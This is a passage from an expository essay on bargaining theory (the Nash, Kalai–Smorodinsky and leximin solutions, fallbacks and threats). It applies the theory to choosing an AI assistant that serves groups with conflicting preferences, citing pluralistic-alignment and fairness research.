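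A group's guaranteed minimum is the most it can secure for itself if everyone else acts against it. Game theorists often use this as the fallback because no party has reason to accept less. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, considers it a horrible starting point for a society because, for any one person, it describes a world in which everyone else is trying to make that person's life as bad as possible. Kosoy also rejects a world without people as the fallback. If a single person prefers that nobody exist, no agreement can make that person better off, so the empty world already counts as Pareto optimal. A group that opposes AI altogether creates the same problem when the fallback is no deployment.

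Kosoy proposes defining the fallback recursively. For one person, the best outcome is whatever that person most wants. For a larger population, we remove each member in turn and find the best outcome for those who remain, which the previous step has already defined. Each person's fallback is their lowest payoff in any of these outcomes, usually the one chosen without them. We then apply the Nash solution to the whole population.

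Suppose one person only wants to exist, and gets a payoff of 1 for existing and 0 otherwise. A second person wants nobody like the first to exist, and gets minus the number of such people who do. Each person's fallback is the payoff they would get if they were removed, which is 0 for the first person and −1 for the second, since the first would then exist. If the first person exists with probability *p*, the gains over the fallback are *p* and 1 − *p*, and their product is largest at *p* = 1/2. With *n* people who want to exist and one who wants them gone, each exists with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 90 percent for nine people, and the expected number who don't exist stays below one however large *n* is. This is much better than letting one malevolent person veto everybody's existence, but it is uncomfortable to give that person's wish any weight. Kosoy herself suggests that it may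 be better to discount "nosy" preferences about how other people's lives should go.

One reader defended the guaranteed minimum, arguing that a low starting point makes people willing to accept a wider range of deals and that no individual can do worse than it. Kosoy replied that not existing is usually at least as good as that minimum, since most people could hardly survive alone, let alone with everyone else against them. The same reader objected to imagining people out of existence. Kosoy also has a version in which the person still exists but the AI system ignores their preferences. Its drawback is that someone whom others hate could have a fallback worse than death.

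In the example, this second version gives a sensible result. If the developer ignored B, it would run P, and if it ignored A, it would run R. The lower of each group's two payoffs is 0, so the fallback is (0, 0) and the Nash solution picks Q. The method quickly becomes impractical with more groups because it requires finding the best outcome for every subset of them, and 20 groups have over a million subsets.

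### Threats

Kosoy also wanted a fallback that threats could not affect. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) had extended his theory to situations in which threats do affect the fallback. In his model, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. After learning each other's threats, each party demands a level of utility. If both demands can be met together, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats. The second stage leads to the Nash solution with the threats as the fallback, so each party chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement.

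Suppose A threatens to flood B's online forums with the output of an unrestricted model. If A carried this out, A would lose 1 and B would lose 4, so the fallback drops from (0, 0) to (−1, −4). This moves the Nash outcome from Q to about (7.17, 2.13), and A benefits from a threat that would hurt both groups. B could respond by threatening a lawsuit that would make B lose 1 and A lose 4. With both threats in place, the fallback is (−5, −5) and the Nash outcome returns to Q. Neither group gains anything over the original agreement, but each will now lose 5 if the talks break down. Both would be better off if the rule took no account of threats.

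A threat also has to be believable. After the talks have failed, A gains nothing by giving up 1 to harm B, so B may doubt that A would do so. This doubt doesn't arise in Nash's model, because threats there are binding commitments. Groups that expect to negotiate again over the next AI model have a stronger reason to carry out their threats, because doing so makes their later threats more believable.

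With three or more groups, some of them can also threaten to make a deal without the rest. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the Nash solution to such cases. They still maximize the product of the parties' gains over their own fallbacks, but they require the agreement to satisfy a constraint based on what each coalition could get by itself. They don't subtract that amount from anyone's payoff, so a coalition's threat has no effect if the ordinary Nash agreement already satisfies the constraint.

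### Power and fairness

Many people will find it unfair that B gets a better deal merely because it can do without the assistant. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection to bargaining solutions in general. He found it plausible that whoever has more to fear from a breakdown will get worse terms, but odd to call those terms just. He was writing about households, where a woman with few prospects outside the family may have to accept an unequal share within it. He added that people in a weak position may underrate their own interests, which would make their terms even worse. The political philosopher Brian Barry made a similar objection to theories that equate justice with mutual advantage. Ken Binmore, by contrast, thinks it is a misunderstanding to read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration.

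The usual reply is that an agreement must leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Otherwise the stronger party will walk away, leaving the weaker one with its fallback, which may be its worst result. The plain sum and other rules that ignore the fallback can fail this test. Han and colleagues compared rules for predicting income from age in North Dakota, where age is about ten times more informative for non-white workers than for white workers. One common rule minimizes the largest gap between any group's accuracy and the best accuracy that group could have. It left white workers worse off than the baseline by 74 percent of what they could have gained. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57 percent of its possible gain, and it cannot leave a group below the baseline if the baseline is one of the available predictors.

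The reply is correct, but it justifies only giving B at least its fallback. When B's fallback rises to 2.5, all three original outcomes still give B more than that, so B would do better to accept any of them than to walk away. The solutions nevertheless move in B's favor because they subtract B's fallback from its payoff. Ray and Vohra's treatment of coalitions shows that a theory of bargaining can use an outside option as a minimum without subtracting it.

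Subtracting the fallback makes sense when the aim is to predict a negotiation. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), an early version of the 1953 paper, derives Nash's solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. A party that loses little from a breakdown can hold out for more than its minimum. A developer who chooses on the groups' behalf need not reproduce that advantage. It can measure gains from a starting point that it can defend as fair and use the real fallback only as a floor. With (0, 0) as the starting point and 2.5 as B's floor, the three solutions would stay at their original outcomes. This works only if B accepts the developer as arbitrator, since a group that expects more from hard bargaining may still refuse.

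## The Nash solution maximizes the product of gains

If *d*_A and *d*_B are the two groups' fallbacks, the Nash solution is the feasible outcome (*u*_A, *u*_B) that leaves neither group below its fallback and maximizes

(*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B).

With the fallback at (0, 0), the product of gains is *u*_A × *u*_B. We only need to check the two edges of Pareto optimal outcomes, because any other outcome could be improved for one group without making the other worse off. On the edge from R to Q, B gets 4 − *a*/6 when A gets *a*. The product would rise until *a* = 12, but the edge ends at *a* = 6, so the best point on it is Q. On the edge from Q to P, B gets 7.5 − 0.75*a*. The product *a*(7.5 − 0.75*a*) peaks at *a* = 5, before this edge begins, so it falls from Q to P. The Nash solution is therefore (6, 3), with a product of 18.

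Two outcomes can't both maximize the product when lotteries are available. For example, (6, 3) and (9, 2) both have a product of 18, but an even lottery between them gives expected gains of (7.5, 2.5), with a product of 18.75.

### Nash's theorem

Nash derived the product rule from four axioms rather than assuming it. He proved that, when two parties can both gain from an agreement, maximizing the product of their gains is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof is short enough to follow in the example.

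We first divide A's utilities by 6 and B's by 3, which scale invariance allows. Q becomes (1, 1), P becomes (1.67, 0) and R becomes (0, 1.33). In any other problem, we would likewise choose units that put the outcome with the largest product at (1, 1).

No feasible outcome can now have a total above 2. Suppose that (2, 0.3) were feasible. Its own product is only 0.6, but a lottery with a 10 percent chance of (2, 0.3) and a 90 percent chance of (1, 1) would be worth (1.1, 0.93), with a product of 1.023. Then (1, 1) would not have the largest product after all. The same argument excludes every outcome with a total above 2, as long as we make the chance small enough. The feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (Nash used a large square with one side on the line where the utilities add up to 2, which also has room for outcomes below the fallback.)

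If everything in the triangle were feasible, symmetry would require the groups to gain equally, because the triangle stays the same when they exchange places. The only Pareto optimal outcome with equal gains is (1, 1), so the rule would have to pick it. Removing the outcomes that the groups cannot actually achieve leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule still picks it. In the original units this is (6, 3), or model Q.

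Anyone who thinks Q is the wrong choice therefore has to reject one of the axioms. The last step of the proof is the most open to doubt. In the original units, the triangle includes deals worth (12, 0) and (0, 6), which no model can deliver, and this step assumes that removing them doesn't change what the groups should accept. Symmetry is also a substantive assumption. Nash described it as equal bargaining skill, and a developer who wants to give a larger group more weight has to drop it.

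Roth showed that we can replace Pareto optimality with individual rationality, in the strict sense that both parties must end up above the fallback. To see why, suppose a rule picked (0.8, 0.8) from the triangle. If we shrink the triangle to 80 percent, (0.8, 0.8) is still available, so by independence the rule must pick it again. But the smaller triangle is the original one in different units, so by scale invariance the rule must pick 80 percent of its earlier choice, which is (0.64, 0.64). The two requirements conflict unless the rule picks (1, 1) from the original triangle.

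### The pull of a group near its fallback

Since logarithms turn products into sums and preserve order, the Nash solution also maximizes

log(*u*_A − *d*_A) + log(*u*_B − *d*_B).

If A's gain *g*_A changes by a small amount Δ_A and B's gain *g*_B by Δ_B, this sum changes by about Δ_A/*g*_A + Δ_B/*g*_B. Each group's marginal weight is therefore one divided by its gain. At Q, the weights are 1/6 for A and 1/3 for B. Moving towards P, A gains 4 units for every 3 that B loses, which counts as 4/6 − 3/3 = −1/3. Moving towards R, A loses 6 units for every 1 that B gains, which counts as −6/6 + 1/3 = −2/3. Both moves lower the sum, so the solution stays at Q. The weights imply an exchange rate of two units of A's utility to one of B's, even though nobody has compared the two groups' utilities. At a 90 percent chance of P and a 10 percent chance of Q, worth (9.6, 0.3), B's weight would be 32 times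 A's.

Nash's own example illustrates the weights. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the Nash solution, Bill trades everything but the box for everything of Jack's but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so a unit of utility has a weight of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but it goes to Jack because 1/5 is more than 2/12. The hat is worth 2 to each of them, and Jack keeps it because 2/5 is more than 2/12.

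The Nash solution therefore depends on the proportion by which each party's gain changes. Frederik Zeuthen had used the same idea in 1930 to explain which side in a negotiation concedes. Suppose A proposes an even mixture of P and Q, worth (8, 1.5), and B proposes Q. A would lose a quarter of its gain by accepting B's proposal, while B would lose half of its gain by accepting A's. B therefore has more reason to risk a breakdown, so A should concede. The party that would lose the larger proportion of its gain always has the proposal with the larger product, and John Harsanyi later showed that Zeuthen's account leads to the Nash solution.

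A group's weight grows without limit as its gain approaches zero. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero no matter how much the others gain, so P would have a product of 0 even if it were worth a million to A. Whenever some agreement helps everyone, the Nash solution therefore does too. With two groups and lotteries, the triangle in Nash's proof also shows that each group gets at least half of its best possible gain, because it gets 1 in the rescaled units and could never get more than 2. By the same argument, each of *n* groups gets at least 1/*n* of its best possible gain.

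The formula cannot select a solution if some group cannot gain. Suppose B's fallback is worth 4, as much as its favorite model, and the developer adds a model worth (2, 4). This model helps A without hurting B, but its product is 0, the same as R's. Nash excluded such cases. Narahari (2012), in the lecture notes *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, calls a problem "essential" if both parties can gain, and deals with the other problems separately. With two parties, Pareto optimality and individual rationality already determine the solution, which gives A as much as possible while B keeps its 4.

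If a third group, C, never uses the assistant and does not care which model the developer deploys, C's gain is 0 under every model. The product of the three gains is then always 0 and cannot help A and B choose. The sensible remedy is to leave C out of the product but still require that C not fall below its fallback. For a group that most wants no AI system at all, the same requirement could rule out every model. A developer also has to be careful about whom it leaves out, because excluding a group with even a slight possible gain would reduce its strong influence on the agreement to a veto.

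### Taking turns to make offers

The axioms concern only the outcome, but a second argument for the Nash solution starts from how people negotiate. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and bargaining continues if a proposal is rejected. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), studied one version in which the parties dislike delay and another in which talks may break down. Each version has a unique perfect equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing its plan at any stage. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided we choose the right fallback and measure utilities in a way that reflects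 the reason for settling.

To see why, suppose that after each rejection there is a 10 percent risk that the talks fail and both groups get (0, 0). Each group will accept 90 percent of what it would get from its own next proposal, and the other group has no reason to offer more. In the example, A proposes (6.34, 2.74) and B proposes (5.71, 3.05). A's 5.71 is 90 percent of 6.34, and B's 2.74 is 90 percent of 3.05, so both proposals have the same product, about 17.4. If the risk is only 1 percent, the proposals are (6.03, 2.97) and (5.97, 3.00). Two different Pareto optimal outcomes with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the outcome with the largest product. As the risk shrinks, both proposals approach that outcome and the advantage of going first disappears.

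Groups that a developer consults, by contrast, usually answer questions or compare responses without making offers to each other, and the developer has a release date. In this theory, deadlines strongly affect the outcome. If A could make one final offer, it would propose P or something very close to it, because B would get nothing by refusing.

The parties are also unlikely to be equally patient. Rubinstein proved that if each party loses a fixed amount per round of delay, and the party that proposes first loses less, that party gets the whole pie. If each party instead discounts the pie by a small percentage per round, a party whose discount rate is half the other's gets about two-thirds. An industry association with paid staff can wait longer than a group of volunteers, but this has no bearing on whose values an assistant should follow.

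Even very patient groups might not reach the Nash solution. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* considers parties who can help or harm each other while they disagree. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with long delays, even though everyone is rational and fully informed. Groups that can organize boycotts or lobby lawmakers during the talks are in this situation.

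The right fallback also depends on why the parties want to settle. If they fear a breakdown, the fallback is what they would get after one, perhaps no assistant at all. If they dislike delay, it is what they get while talks continue, probably the model already deployed. The alternating-offers result is a good reason to expect equally patient parties who can hold out for a long time to reach something like the Nash solution. It is a much weaker reason for a developer to impose that solution on groups that never negotiated, and in that case the argument for it has to rest mostly on the axioms.

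### Estimating the gains from people's judgments

A developer has to estimate the groups' utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong et al., first circulated in March 2024 and since revised) analyzes how well this can work. The paper begins with three responses, X, Y and Z. Half the population values them at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1/2 and 1. If we pool everyone's comparisons, each response wins half the time against each of the others. A single reward model then gives no basis for choosing among them, and may end up favoring X or Z, either of which gives half the population nothing. If the data record which half made each comparison, a developer can learn a separate reward function for each half, and Y has the largest product of the two groups' rewards.

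Keeping the labels is not enough to favor Y, because the two rewards add up to 1 for every response, so a plain sum would rank all responses equally. The result also depends on ruling out lotteries, because a coin toss between X and Z is worth 1/2 to each half, the same as Y. The Nash version of the method considers only policies that give a fixed response to each prompt.

The method assumes that each group's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of a prompt and response, such as those a pretrained model computes internally. The groups can weight the features differently, but their weights must all be combinations of the same *r* patterns, where *r* is much smaller than *d*. The method estimates all the groups' rewards together, so each group's comparisons help identify the shared patterns. It then builds a confidence set for each group of reward functions that are still plausible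 given the data. It scores every policy by the product of the groups' rewards in the least favorable plausible case.

Suppose A's gains are known to be 6 from Q and 7 from a new model. B's gains are estimated from data to be between 2.7 and 3.3 from Q, and between 2 and 4 from the new model. At the midpoints, the product of gains is 21 for the new model and 18 for Q. In the worst case, it is 14 for the new model and 16.2 for Q, so the method picks Q. This caution is useful because a search over many policies tends to find the ones whose rewards are overestimated.

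With *n* comparisons from each of *M* groups, Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's geometric mean of rewards (the *M*th root of their product) falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

*C*\* √[(*r*² + *dr*² log *d* / *M* + log(*M*/δ)) / *n*],

with probability at least 1 − δ. *C*\* is larger when the data say little about the kind of responses the best policy gives, and it depends on the group with the poorest coverage. Four times as many comparisons per group halve the bound. More groups also help, because they share the work of finding the common patterns, but the effect is smaller. With the 24 features, 3 patterns and 24 groups of the paper's simulation, and δ at 5 percent, ten times as many comparisons per group would lower the bound by 68 percent. Ten times as many groups would lower it by about a third if *C*\* stayed the same.

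A small error in the geometric mean can mean a large loss for one group. Doubling the reward of one group out of 24 raises the geometric mean by only 3 percent. The researchers also bound the proportion by which one group could still gain without anyone else losing, and that bound is *M* times as large as the bound on the error.

In the simulation, the 24 groups formed three clusters with different preferences. The method came closer to the best Nash policy than estimating each group's rewards separately. Pooling the comparisons left a substantial gap no matter how much data there was, even when every group had equal weight. This supports keeping track of who made each judgment, though the researchers built the simulation to satisfy their assumptions and did not train a language model. They assumed, among other things, that group membership is known and stable, that the groups differ enough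 to reveal all the shared patterns, and that nobody answers strategically.

The guarantees also depend on the constant that keeps every reward above a positive minimum. Gains over a real fallback can be close to zero, where the same error matters much more. An error of 0.1 changes a gain of 3 by about 3 percent and a gain of 0.3 by a third. An appendix gives the formula with each group's fallback subtracted, but a developer using it would need especially good data on the groups that gain least.

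### The cost of training on a product

Training a model to maximize a product also takes more computation than training it to maximize a sum, as Xiong and Singh (2025) explain in *Projection Optimization*. Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, the best policy under a weighted sum has a simple formula. We take the probability that each group's separately trained model gives to a response, raise it to the power of that group's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. A developer with one trained model per group can therefore change the weights without retraining. No such formula exists for the product, so the direct approach is to train on the combined reward and retrain whenever the rule changes.

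Xiong and Singh consider a family of rules that maximize

(Σ αᵢ *r*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for group or objective *i*, αᵢ is its weight and *p* is at most 1. At *p* = 1 this is a weighted sum. It approaches a weighted product as *p* approaches 0, and the smallest reward as *p* goes to minus infinity. Their method sets a target score and turns the search for it into a series of weighted sums.

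If the target in the example is a product of 18 and the weights start equal, the first choice is P at (10, 0). The nearest point with a product of 18 is about (10.30, 1.75). Moving from P to that point mostly raises B's utility, so the next weights are 15 percent for A and 85 percent for B. These select Q, narrowly ahead of R. The average of P and Q is (8, 1.5), and the direction from there to the nearest point with a product of 18 gives weights of about 21 and 79 percent, which select Q again. Every later round also selects Q, so the average moves towards Q at (6, 3). The weights approach 1/3 and 2/3, which are in the same ratio as the marginal weights at Q, 1/6 and 1/3. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce the Nash solution here, but only with weights that depend on the solution itself. A developer also has to supply the target, and would not know in advance that 18 is the highest product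 the groups can achieve.

Xiong and Singh tested the method on the language model Llama 2 7B, using seven rounds and *p* = 0.5, which is between the sum and the product. They combined objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness, not the preferences of different groups of people. With equal weights on those two objectives, their method ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on fixed weighted sums. The advantage was much smaller for harmlessness and humor, and one of the other methods did slightly better at one setting of the weights.

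Training directly on the combined reward did far worse, ending 1.314 from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness. Xiong and Singh suspect this was because they had to replace negative rewards with 0, which removes any signal about how to improve them. This problem would be worse with a product of gains, because if one group starts below its fallback and the developer sets its gain to 0, the whole product is 0, and small changes in any other group's gain have no effect on it.

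## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes shares of the best possible gain

The Nash solution does not take into account each group's best possible gain. At Q, A gets 60 percent of its best possible gain and B gets 75 percent of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes these two shares equal and as large as possible.

To find this outcome, we draw a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point and take the last feasible point on it. In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 4), so B gets 0.4 units for every unit A gets. The line leaves the feasible set through the edge from Q to P, where B gets 7.5 − 0.75*a* when A gets *a*. Setting 0.4*a* equal to 7.5 − 0.75*a* gives *a* = 7.5/1.15, or about 6.52, and B gets about 2.61. Each party therefore gets about 65 percent of its best possible gain, which is 10 for A and 4 for B.

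If *b*_A and *b*_B are the coordinates of the ideal point, the solution is the Pareto optimal outcome at which

(*u*_A − *d*_A) / (*b*_A − *d*_A) = (*u*_B − *d*_B) / (*b*_B − *d*_B).

The rule is scale invariant because changing the unit of A's utility multiplies the top and bottom of A's fraction by the same number, and shifting the zero point changes neither. Any other outcome gives at least one group a smaller share, so the rule also maximizes the smaller of the two shares. If lotteries are allowed, each group's share is at least half, because a coin toss between the two groups' favorite agreements gives each group at least half of its best possible gain.

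Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits the rule to Howard Raiffa, who studied it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. A developer choosing among P, Q and R is in much the same position as the arbiter.

### Which best outcome counts

The ideal point can be defined using each group's best outcome among all feasible agreements, or among only those that leave no group below the fallback. Kıbrıs (2008) uses the second definition in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The two definitions agree when the fallback is (0, 0), since no model is worth less than 0 to either group.

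The two definitions give different solutions if B's fallback rises to 2.5. Under the narrower definition, A's best outcome falls to 6.67 and the solution is (3.83, 3.36), as in the earlier table. If we still count P as A's best outcome, although B would veto it, A's target stays at 10 and equal shares lead to (4.74, 3.21), which is better for A. The narrower definition suits a shared assistant better, because A gives up nothing by "conceding" an outcome that B was entitled to refuse.

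### The theorem for two parties

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that four axioms determine a unique solution for two parties. Three are also Nash's: Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. The fourth, individual monotonicity, replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Kıbrıs, the new rule grew out of a controversy over whether unchosen options really are irrelevant.

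Roth points out that the proof needs only restricted monotonicity, a weaker axiom under which neither party loses if the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. To see how this works in the example, we first rescale utilities so that each group's fallback is 0 and its best possible outcome is 1. P becomes (1, 0), Q becomes (0.6, 0.75) and R becomes (0, 1).

Suppose the menu contained only P, R and a model X worth (0.65, 0.65). The feasible set would be the same if the groups swapped places, so symmetry would require equal gains and Pareto optimality would then select X. Now the developer adds Q. Each group's best possible outcome is still 1, so restricted monotonicity requires that neither group get less than 0.65. But X lies on the edge from Q to P, and no feasible outcome gives one group more than 0.65 without giving the other less. The rule must therefore still select (0.65,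 0.65). Removing X from the menu doesn't change this result, because a mixture of P and Q has the same value.

The Nash solution would also select X from the smaller menu, but it would switch to Q once Q became available, leaving A worse off. Individual monotonicity forbids this. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies that condition, but it depends on each group's best possible outcome even when nobody chooses that outcome.

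### The cost of equal shares

Moving from Q to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome raises A's share by 5 percentage points and lowers B's by 10. The difference can be larger with other menus. Suppose we replace Q with a model worth (5, 4), which gives B its best possible gain and A half of its own. The Nash solution selects this model. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes in a one-third chance of P, which gives each group two-thirds of its best possible gain, or (6.67, 2.67). Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, proves that this is the furthest apart the two solutions can be when both groups' utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In Steinerberger's view, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores B's advantage here, while the Nash solution perhaps overemphasizes it.

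When the amounts exchanged are smaller, B can lose much more for each unit A gains. If the new model were worth (9, 4), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be about (9.09, 3.64). B would give up 9 percent of its best possible gain so that A could get another 1 percent of its own. A has some claim to equal treatment when it would otherwise get half of what it wants and B would get everything. It is harder to see why A should be able to demand so much from B for such a small improvement when it already gets 90 percent.

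A different objection is that A can no longer get 10 once B gets anything at all. Raiffa had another rule that takes this into account. The groups move from the fallback in very small steps, dividing each increase in proportion to what each could still gain if the other kept what it had already secured. In the example, the most each group could still get shrinks along the way, and the path ends at about (6.22, 2.84), between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes. Steinerberger finds that this rule generally lies roughly midway between the other two, though it is harder to calculate because it requires solving a differential equation.

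### Gauthier's version

The philosopher David Gauthier made the same idea part of a theory of morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He began with what people give up. Each person first claims the most they could get from cooperation, and their relative concession is the part of that possible gain they do not receive:

(*b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) / (*b*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Since a party's share and its relative concession add up to 1, this is the same as making the smallest share as large as possible. In the example, both groups concede about 35 percent.

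Gauthier thought that rational people would accept this agreement because any other would require somebody to concede more than anyone needs to. He also restricted the fallback so that nobody could gain a bargaining advantage by making others worse off. For instance, A could not improve its terms by threatening to flood B's forums. His argument therefore depends on a moral judgment about the starting point as well as on the rule.

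### Three or more groups

The construction can fail badly with three groups. Suppose groups A, B and C can choose between only two models. Model AC gives A and C everything they want and B nothing, while model BC gives B and C everything they want and A nothing. If each group's utility runs from 0 to 1, a mixture that uses AC with probability *t* and BC otherwise gives A a utility of *t*, B a utility of 1 − *t* and C a utility of 1.

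A and B cannot both match C's share of 1. The only feasible outcome with equal shares for all three is the fallback, where everyone gets 0. This is the last feasible point on the line from the fallback to the ideal point. But a coin toss between the two models would give A and B a share of one half each and C a share of 1.

Roth proved that with three or more parties no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. To see why, suppose the developer adds model AB, which gives A and B everything they want and C nothing. Before the addition, any Pareto optimal rule had to give C its full 1. Afterwards all three groups are in the same position, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require two-thirds for each. C has lost a third, even though the menu has grown and each group's best possible outcome is still 1. (Roth's own proof adds a somewhat larger set of outcomes,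 but the conflict is the same.)

The argument does not use scale invariance, so comparing utilities between the groups would not remove the problem. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar, 2015) shows that dropping symmetry does not help either. The three models illustrate why. If only AC and BC are available, a Pareto optimal rule must give C its full 1. If only AB and BC are available, it must give B 1, and if only AB and AC are available, it must give A 1. If no group may lose when the third model is added, all three groups must get 1 when all the models are available, but their utilities can never add up to more than 2. A developer who gave larger groups more weight would therefore face the same conflict.

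Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed the rule by using leximin, which maximizes the smallest share, then the second smallest without lowering the smallest, and so on. Leximin selects the coin toss when only AC and BC are available, and gives each group two-thirds when all three models are.

C still loses when model AB is added, so Imai had to weaken the monotonicity axiom. The original version says that C must not lose if the feasible set grows while A's and B's best outcomes stay the same. The weaker version applies only if the set of utility combinations available to A and B also stays the same. Model AB lets A and B both get their best outcomes at once, which was impossible before, so the weaker axiom no longer applies to C. With two groups, the versions are equivalent because the only combinations to consider are the other group's own utilities.

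Imai's characterization also includes Nash's independence axiom, limited to cases where the ideal point stays the same. Together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, these two axioms uniquely determine the leximin version.

Leximin gives the group with the smallest share absolute priority, so the other groups can lose a lot. Suppose one model gives 99 groups 90 percent of their best possible gain and a hundredth group 50 percent, and each group has a favorite model that is worthless to everyone else. Leximin would choose the hundredth group's favorite with 29 percent probability and the original model otherwise, which gives every group an expected share of about 64 percent. The other 99 groups each lose about 26 percentage points, while the hundredth gains 14. The Nash solution would keep the original model.

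Someone who follows Rawls in giving priority to the worst off might accept this result. But a group that gets a small share of its best possible gain is not necessarily badly off in any ordinary sense. The hundredth group may want something extreme, so that even a decent compromise gives it only half of what it hoped for.

### Groups that share one predictor

The most detailed use of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in machine learning is the fairness criterion that Han and colleagues propose for groups who share a predictor. Let *R*_g(*f*) be predictor *f*'s average error for group *g*, let *f*₀ be the baseline, and let *f*\*_g be the best available predictor for that group alone. The group's relative improvement is

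ρ_g(*f*) = [*R*_g(*f*₀) − *R*_g(*f*)] / [*R*_g(*f*₀) − *R*_g(*f*\*_g)].

The rule selects the predictor that maximizes the smallest relative improvement among the groups. With two groups, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with the baseline as the fallback.

The North Dakota case shows how much it matters whether shortfalls are divided by each group's best possible gain. The rule that left white workers below the baseline there, minimax regret, minimizes the largest shortfall of any group from its own best result. White workers' relative improvement was −74 percent and non-white workers' was 82 percent. If white workers could gain 1 unit and non-white workers 10, roughly the ratio in the data, white workers ended up about 1.7 units short of their best result and non-white workers 1.8. These shortfalls are nearly equal, as minimax regret requires, but white workers' shortfall is larger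 than the most they could have gained.

Han and colleagues checked how often groups differ in this way. They used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the log income of full-time employees in all 50 states. They grouped workers by sex or by race and used one feature at a time: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the householder. For each of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature, they divided one group's largest possible improvement by the other's. This gap ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27 percent of the combinations, and in 26 percent one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

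Three of the more uneven cases show what minimax regret did.

| State and feature | Groups | Gap ratio | Relative improvement under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, age | white, non-white | 0.10 | −74%, 82% |
| North Dakota, education | men, women | 0.33 | −28%, 58% |
| Hawaii, age | white, non-white | 3.48 | 78%, 24% |

In each case, minimax regret gave the group with more to gain a larger share of its best possible gain, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalized the shares. Han and colleagues chose these states because their ratios were extreme, so the table does not show how much harm minimax regret usually does. The full survey is better evidence that unequal possible gains are common, especially between racial groups. For the question of whether someone was the householder, the ratio was below 0.5 or above 2 in 43 of the 50 states when they divided workers by race,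 but in only three when they divided workers by sex.

Using all four features at once usually made the groups' possible gains more alike. In California, the ratios were 1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race. North Dakota's ratio by race rose from 0.10 to 0.32, so non-white workers could still gain about three times as much as white workers.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves no group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the available predictors. The solution chooses the predictor that maximizes the smallest relative improvement of any group. Choosing the baseline would give every group a relative improvement of 0, so the chosen predictor must give every group at least 0. If the baseline is not an available predictor, some groups may lose. A developer who uses an older model as the fallback can keep this guarantee by including that model among the available predictors.

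This guarantee keeps each group from falling below its baseline, but it does not settle who counts as making a concession. Han and colleagues measure a group's best result over all available predictors, including ones that would harm another group. In North Dakota, the best predictor for non-white workers is even worse for white workers than the minimax regret solution, which left them below the baseline. If white workers could veto such predictors, the best possible improvement for non-white workers would be smaller, and equal shares would give them less than the 57 percent they got under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

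Shares are also hard to estimate for a group with little to gain. Suppose a developer uses a sample to choose a predictor. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the smallest relative improvement across groups is below the best possible by at most a constant times ε/Δ. Here ε is the largest error in estimating any group's risk, which typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and Δ is the smallest amount that any group could gain. If Δ is ten times smaller, the bound is ten times larger, and the developer would need about a hundred times as much data to restore it.

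### From income predictions to values

The groups in these experiments both want accurate predictions of their income. They conflict only because one linear model has to fit different patterns, and a predictor with a separate slope for each group would serve them both. A and B, by contrast, disagree about what the assistant should do. A better model might find a compromise that both prefer to Q, but B would still object to the answers that A most wants.

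The income study also has a common measure of error, so a developer could compare the groups' improvements directly. Han and colleagues prefer to compare shares because some groups' incomes are easier to predict than others'. A's and B's utilities have no common measure. Equal shares can be calculated without one, but the method's success on prediction errors is not evidence that 65 percent means the same thing to A and B.

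For a linear model, finding the best predictor for one group is a routine calculation, but finding A's best possible assistant would require training a language model for A alone and asking A how much it values the result. If the developer put little effort into that model and it was worth only 8 to A instead of 10, Q would give both groups 75 percent of their best possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then select Q, and A's utility would fall from 6.52 to 6.

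## The egalitarian solution equalizes gains

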